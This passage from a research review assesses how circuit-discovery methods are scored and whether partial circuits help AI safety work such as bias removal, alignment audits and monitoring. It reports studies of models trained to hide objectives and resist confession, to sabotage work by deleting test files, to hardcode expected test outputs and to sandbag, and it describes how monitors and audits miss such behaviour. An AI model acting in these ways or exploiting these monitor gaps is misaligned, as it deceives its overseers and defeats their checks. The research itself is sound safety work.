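where C is the recovered circuit, Rᵢ is one of the references and s is a measure such as recall. Testers should not merge the references into one long list. Suppose edges 1, 2 and 3 form one working route, and edges 4, 5 and 6 form another. A method that returned edges 1 and 5 would have a precision of 1 against the merged list, even if the two edges do nothing together.

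More references also make lucky matches more likely. In a network with 100 edges, a random set of 10 has an expected recall of 0.10 against one 10-edge reference. If it is scored against 85 independent references and only the best match counts, the expected recall is about 0.36. Real alternatives usually overlap, which would reduce the effect, but testers should still report how random circuits score against the same references.

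The greater difficulty is that nobody can list all the valid circuits in a language model. Chen and colleagues repeated their IOI search 20 times, and the circuits it found together contained 7,382 different edges. A method could get a low score for returning a valid circuit that is missing from the list of reference circuits.

Sometimes the task needs to be divided instead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits in the same model. IOI may be an example. When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges of their smallest circuit, the search could not find a good circuit for all IOI prompts, and average accuracy fell to 52.3%. It did find good circuits when they treated prompts with the indirect object first and prompts with the subject first as separate tasks. A tester who accepted either of those circuits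 as a reference for all of IOI would give full credit to a circuit found for only one of the two prompt orders.

### Scoring only the edges that recur

Another response is to run a search many times and build the reference from edges that keep appearing. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, defines an edge's stability as

s(e) = (1/B) Σ 1[e ∈ E⁽ᵇ⁾]

where B is the number of runs and the sum counts the runs whose circuit E⁽ᵇ⁾ contains edge e. The consensus circuit consists of all edges with a stability of at least τ. Li and Subramani use the same kind of threshold to combine circuits from individual prompts.

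Taking the consensus of several runs removes valid alternatives along with noise. Suppose ten runs all include edge S, six add edge A and four add edge B, and either A or B is enough to complete the circuit. With τ = 1, the consensus is S alone, which doesn't work. With τ = 0.5, the consensus is S and A, so a method that returns S and B has a recall of 1/2, even though its circuit works equally well.

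The threshold mattered in the copying experiment because Pythia-1.4B's strict core had only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while the core shared by most conditions had almost all of it. Chen and colleagues found that 20 IOI circuits, averaging 929 edges each, had only 11 edges in common. Those 11 edges still produced the right name more than 90% of the time. But if they were the reference, each of the 20 circuits would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01. A consensus reference is therefore better for measuring recall, with edges outside it left unscored.

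The result also depends on what changes between runs. Parekh kept the prompt and model fixed and varied only the thresholds for pruning a graph of dictionary features. If each setting is stricter than the last, the consensus is the strictest circuit, so he chose settings that were strict in different ways. Patching the nodes of the consensus circuit had 57% of the effect of patching every node found under any setting.

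*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies a similar rule to image classifiers. It repeats the search with random parts of the data deleted, and leaves out components that don't appear often enough. The circuits were highly stable across 40 repetitions. But a stable circuit isn't necessarily correct, because a search with a consistent bias will make the same mistake every time.

A better search method can avoid some variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces CEAP, whose circuits changed less than EAP-IG's when the researchers drew new prompts from the same distribution. The two methods' circuits were similarly faithful. Where repeated searches are necessary, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three and keeping the edges found in most of them. This takes a lot of computation, as finding their 75 circuits used about 736 hours of GPU time.

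### Scoring by behaviour

Testers can also ignore overlap and measure only how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, which is called its faithfulness. This is fair to every valid alternative, provided the score distinguishes better circuits from worse ones. Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness scores do this.

They compared circuits in pairs of equal size, as described earlier, so that neither could do better simply by keeping more of the model. They measured faithfulness, F, on 100 prompts as the negative of the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the circuit's. On another 100 prompts, they measured Q, the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the model. (For Greater-Than, Q was the share of valid answers.) Faithfulness misranks a pair if

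Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

where B is the better circuit and W the worse one. For example, suppose B agrees with the model on 98% of prompts and W on 96%, but their KL divergences are 0.12 and 0.10. Faithfulness then selects W.

The next table gives misranking rates for circuits found by four methods on IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and acronyms. Edge-SP is a version of Subnetwork Probing that learns a mask over edges. The columns show what the researchers substituted for the signals outside the circuit when they measured faithfulness. For Q, they always substituted activations from other prompts. The figures in parentheses are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the worse circuit in a misranked pair.

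| Method | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

A score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half of the pairs that aren't tied. With activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of all pairs, including ties. With zeros, it was often little better than guessing. Other measures did not solve the problem. With activations from other prompts and the four methods pooled, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, the logit difference 16.4%, and a similar measure based on probabilities 17.6%.

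The losses in the first column are small. Each of the 100 test prompts was run with three sets of replacement activations, so a loss of one point is three answers out of 300. Another sample of prompts might reverse many of these rankings. Some disagreement is also natural because KL divergence depends on the whole output distribution and Q only on the chosen answer. The evidence against zero replacement is stronger. When the researchers made their own candidates by swapping edges in and out of the Greater-Than reference, faithfulness measured with zero replacement misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

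### The effect of replaced signals

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion. A faithfulness test replaces signals that the circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the model, and one circuit may score higher than another because the replacements disrupt it less.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that differed in Q by at least half a point and that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals to restore, and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

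They reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside signals was enough. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors, although the procedure had 50 chances to succeed on each pair. It would help to know how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking. Testers also can't simply restore signals in every evaluation, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit can't compute itself.

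Q is also measured with replaced signals, and it checks only behaviour. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can therefore score well without containing the model's actual mechanism. Their results for InterpBench, where the intended circuit is known, include a clear example. In the model for task 2, the reference circuit, converted to edges as described earlier, agreed with the full model on 97.8% of answers. The circuits found by each of the four methods had the same number of edges and did better on average, with scores from 98.5% to 100%. Ranking by Q would therefore put the known circuit below typical results from every method. *CircuitKIT* recommends reporting overlap and faithfulness together, which would at least make such a case visible.

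## Whether a partly correct circuit is useful for safety

Suppose 15 dictionary features in a model carry an unwanted behaviour, and two methods search for them. The first returns nine features, all correct, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 9/15 = 0.6. The second returns 25, including all 15 correct ones, so its precision is 15/25 = 0.6 and its recall is 1. F1, which combines the two, is the same for both methods:

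2 × 1 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75

The narrow circuit misses features, and the broad one includes features unrelated to the behaviour. Which error is worse depends on how researchers want to use the circuit.

### What each error costs

If they want to remove the behaviour, deleting the narrow circuit leaves six features in place. Those six may be enough to keep the behaviour going, especially if some act as backups, as several heads do in the IOI circuit. Deleting the broad circuit removes all 15 features, but also ten others that the model may need for other work. The broad circuit is the better choice if retraining can repair that damage.

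An auditor looking for a hidden objective may need only one good lead. If just one of the 15 features would reveal the objective, and the narrow circuit's nine are a random selection from the 15, the chance that it includes the revealing one is 60%. If any of three features would do, the chance rises to 96%. The broad circuit is certain to include the revealing features because it contains all 15, but ten of its 25 features are false leads. Checking them takes an auditor extra time, which is usually tolerable.

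When a circuit is used to flag conversations for people to examine, the number of false positives depends on how often its wrong features are active, which its precision over features doesn't measure. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve the behaviour, and each activates one of the 15 correct features, all equally likely. A monitor based on the narrow circuit flags about 60 of the 100, and one based on the broad circuit flags them all. But if each of the ten wrong features is active on a different 0.1% of the ordinary conversations, the broad circuit also flags 999 harmless ones. Its precision over conversations is then only 9%, although its precision over features is 60%.

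High recall matters most when arguing that the behaviour is absent. Showing that the narrow circuit's nine features are inactive proves little, because the other six could still produce the behaviour. The broad circuit covers all 15, and its extra features can only cause false alarms. However, a recall of 1 only means that the method found everything in the reference. If the reference omits a third of the features that can produce the behaviour, that third goes unexamined even when recall is 1.

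### Removing an unwanted behaviour

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gave an early demonstration that a rough circuit can be good enough for removal. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Their method, SHIFT, then worked as follows:

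1. They searched for a circuit of dictionary features that explained the classifier's accuracy, and found 67 features.
2. A person inspected each feature and judged whether it was relevant to the profession.
3. They set the 55 irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those features still removed.

They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, a gender accuracy of 50% means the classifier's answers contain no information about gender. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

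| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT didn't need an exact circuit. The precision and recall of the 55 features are unknown because there was no reference circuit to compare them with, and SHIFT removed them without using the edges between them. Some gender information remained, but too little to do much harm. The choice of unit mattered more than the exactness of the circuit. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them, and even neurons chosen with the help of gender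 labels gave much worse results than the features did.

*SAEBench* (2025) turned this experiment into a score for comparing autoencoders:

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_abl its accuracy after the removal, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Applied to the profession accuracies in the table, the formula gives SHIFT 26.6/31.1, or 0.86, and the features chosen with gender labels get the same. Applied to the worst group, it gives SHIFT 0.76 and the other selection only 0.57. An average can therefore make two removals look equally good when one still fails a particular group badly.

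Finding more of the unwanted features may improve removal. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, and the worst group's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the new version used labelled, balanced data to choose up to 200 features, whereas the 76.0% matches the figure Marks and colleagues obtained by human judgement. More features aren't always necessary. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) needed fewer than SHIFT on the same task, and much less computing time.

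Removal can also fail even when a circuit matches its reference perfectly, if the units are too coarse. Li and Subramani measured this with a "specificity gap", which is the fall in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit, minus the average fall after removing the circuits of five other tasks. For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 40 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 39 on average, the gap is 1 point.

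For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, found with EAP-IG, the gap between damage to the circuit's own task and damage to other tasks was 0.7 points. Deleting such a circuit to remove one behaviour would therefore damage unrelated behaviours about as much. The gap for circuits of neurons was 29.4 points. Dictionary features, tested only on Gemma-2 2B, were about as specific as neurons. There were exceptions in both directions. Deleting the components that belonged only to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but 25% on other tasks, while deleting the neuron circuit for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged.

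Their results also cast doubt on using overlap to judge whether a method has found the right parts for a particular task. Component circuits that two different search methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. High overlap with a reference may therefore depend more on the search method than on the task.

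Preserving a wanted behaviour is harder than finding the circuit behind it. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), who developed the CircuitKIT toolkit, searched Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for the circuit behind its refusals of harmful requests. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with those from harmless requests, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests. When they instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, the model leaned towards complying with harmful requests, even more than it normally does with harmless ones. This is one circuit from one run, and zero ablation often distorts a model. But compressing a model down to its "refusal circuit" because of the 85% result could produce a model that refuses less.

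### Finding a hidden objective

Auditing experiments let developers test their methods on a model with a fault known to the people who trained it. In the best-known one, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. According to the documents, reward models have 52 odd biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of scoring well with reward models.

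Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to identify the cause and more than 90% of the biases. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model contained information about the invented biases. Elapsed hours are the hours when at least one member was working, and researcher-hours are the total hours worked by all members.

| Team | Access | Autoencoders | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours | Succeeded |
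|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Not allowed | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | More than 14 | More than 70 | No |

None of the successful approaches required a circuit. The researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked at which features were active. One of them led to the invented documents, and the rest of the list was then easy to get by searching the data or asking the model. Team 2 found the same kind of feature eighth in a list of active features, so the list could contain several irrelevant features and still be useful. A single feature has very low recall under a recovery score, yet it was enough. Conservative scoring of role descriptions would also have undervalued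 it, because an incomplete label can still lead an auditor to the right documents.

It's less clear how much the features added. Team 3 succeeded without them. It wrote the start of answers in which the model seemed to be planning what to conceal, had the model continue them, and then searched the data for the terms that came up. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced Team 1's use of features, although features did better on some other prompts. The comparison with Team 4 doesn't isolate the value of interpretability either, because that team also lacked the training data. The task was also unusually easy in one respect, because the data contained documents that explicitly described the biases.

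Automated auditors can repeat such tests many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to confess to it.

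Their auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This rule suits an audit because false leads don't count against a run. The table gives the success rate for some of the tools, each used alongside ordinary conversation.

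| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's answers, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

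The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they made a large difference in one case, where the model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs by conversation alone. It succeeded in eight runs when it used features related to AI governance to guide its questions. Two of the tools that use a helper model succeeded in 15 of 16.

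Another case shows that finding the correct location may not help. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which are directly related to that behaviour. The agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The autoencoder would get credit under a recovery score, although the audit failed.

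Sheshadri and colleagues found that how a model acquired a behaviour mattered a great deal. Tools that use a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The same tools lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. All the behaviours came from narrow additional training, so they may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that emerges gradually.

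### Flagging cases for people to examine

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that combines automatic flags with human review. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting test files, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts and scored them for several kinds of bad behaviour. A human auditor, given two hours, then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and correctly classified all five models.

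The agent's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged the sabotage in almost every individual transcript, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them. One of the most helpful scores measured how bizarre the model's behaviour was. Such a vague signal has low precision, but this did little harm because a person checked the results. The test used no circuits or features, and the saboteurs made no effort to hide, so it doesn't establish how well the method would work on a model that tried to hide.

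Circuits and features could supply flags of the same kind, but the evidence is weaker. A flag must work on new cases, but Li and Subramani's neuron circuits had little in common from one example to the next, and their feature circuits were only slightly more consistent. A monitor that tracks features found on one set of prompts may therefore miss the same behaviour on another.

The UK's AI Security Institute saw misses of this sort in a game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes and sparse autoencoders helped identify the sandbagging models, but they were fragile and easily confused, which led to false negatives. A false negative is a lost opportunity when the flag supplements other checks, but it is much more serious if developers treat the lack of a flag as evidence that a model is safe.

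### Arguing that a behaviour is absent

People who disagree about the value of partial circuits are often thinking of different uses. Some hold that incomplete understanding already helps. SHIFT and the auditing game support this view, as does a circuit that Marks and Rager's team found for subject-verb agreement. The circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, but it still revealed two pathways that the model uses to choose the verb. In all these cases, researchers could check the result by other means, such as a balanced test set or the training data.

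In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, by contrast, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue that a circuit used for guarantees has to describe the network's behaviour on all inputs, because attackers and optimisation processes seek out the exceptions. In their example, researchers edit a reward model to bring it closer to human values, and a model trained against it may then find the situations in which the edit fails.

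One test of how published circuits behave in bad cases covered the circuits for IOI, docstring completion and Greater-Than. For each task, it paired every one of 1,000 prompts with every one of 1,000 sources of replacement activations, giving one million combinations. The table gives the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
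|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a necklace or a kiss. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in these contexts. In seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst cases, the replacement activations came from the same piece of code, and a variable name from that code appeared in the answer. The Greater-Than circuit was more robust, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

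The test was harsher than the original one for IOI, in which the two prompts differed only in their names. Here they could also differ in the object and the place, which may account for some of the high averages. The results are still a problem for anyone who wants to rely on these circuits, since all the prompts were ordinary examples of the task. The same three circuits often serve as references, so a method with perfect recall against them would reproduce their failures.

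Sampling can provide a limited guarantee. If testers draw n independent cases and take a slightly higher percentile of the sample, by a margin ε, as their estimate of the true percentile p, then

P(estimate ≥ true value) ≥ 1 − exp(−2nε²)

An exact version of the calculation requires far fewer cases. With 1,049 cases, testers can take the sample's 99.5th percentile and be 95% confident that the true 99th percentile is no higher. But this puts no limit on the values in the remaining 1% of cases, which would be 10,000 a day for a system used a million times a day. It also applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

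A mathematical proof could cover every input, but it has to allow for whatever the circuit leaves unexplained. Suppose a circuit favours the right answer by at least 3 logits, and each unexplained component could reduce that margin by up to 0.1. With ten such components, the worst case is a reduction of 1, so the proof still guarantees a margin of 2. With 40, the worst case is a reduction of 4, and the proof can no longer guarantee the right answer, even if the components' effects nearly always cancel in practice. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. More faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds, but small errors with no apparent structure accumulated and weakened them.

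Such unexplained parts are considerable even in small language models. The autoencoders in *Sparse Feature Circuits* left between 1% and 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations unexplained. Removing the unexplained part of the residual stream badly hurt the model's performance. A proof that relied on the features alone would have to allow for the worst-case effect of that part.

Auditing results can support a claim of absence too, but only as far as their detection rate allows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit would find it 58% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

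0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 0.045

or 4.5%. On the hardest type of model in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate the chance would fall only to 8%. Even these figures are optimistic, because AuditBench's agent always lists ten possibilities and never has to decide that a model is clean. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies the same difficulty as a major challenge for audits, since auditors have to ask whether they caught everything.

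The evidence that developers cite comes mainly from behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues explain that Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report relies partly on alignment audits of models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 to argue that the company's models are unlikely to sabotage it. Their own test of whether such audits work used transcripts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes findings about the model's internals, such as the effects of suppressing representations associated with being tested. Such experiments require features or directions with a known effect on behaviour, but not a complete circuit. None of this evidence depends on a method's score against a reference circuit.

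### Whether better scores lead to better outcomes

No published study seems to have tested whether a higher recovery score predicts a better safety outcome. The closest evidence relates faithfulness to outcomes that have little to do with safety, and faithfulness can misrank circuits even by their behaviour. Seth and colleagues used ten methods to rank the parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by importance, removed the lowest-ranked 30%, and measured how much accuracy the model kept on a set of yes-or-no questions. Methods with more faithful circuits tended to preserve less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

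That figure comes from one model and one task, and the relationship changed sign on other tasks. When the researchers stored the less important parts at lower numerical precision instead of removing them, faithfulness measured by deleting everything outside the circuit predicted the outcome, with a correlation of 0.73 across nine methods, but faithfulness measured by substituting activations from other prompts did not. They suggest this is because deletion resembles the damage done by low precision more than substitution does. In a third experiment, retraining only the 30% of the model ranked highest by a circuit worked no better, on average, than retraining a random 30%.

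AuditBench gives a similar warning for an outcome that does concern safety. It first checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour, and tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. A score for the tool alone can't show that some agents hardly used a good tool, or that others followed its false leads and neglected questions that would have worked.

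A direct test would give auditors or editors several versions of a known circuit, with controlled numbers of missing and extra parts, and measure how well they did at each of the four uses. This requires a model with both a known circuit and a worrying behaviour. InterpBench provides known circuits, but only in tiny models that perform harmless tasks. The circuits that produce the worrying behaviours in AuditBench's models are unknown.
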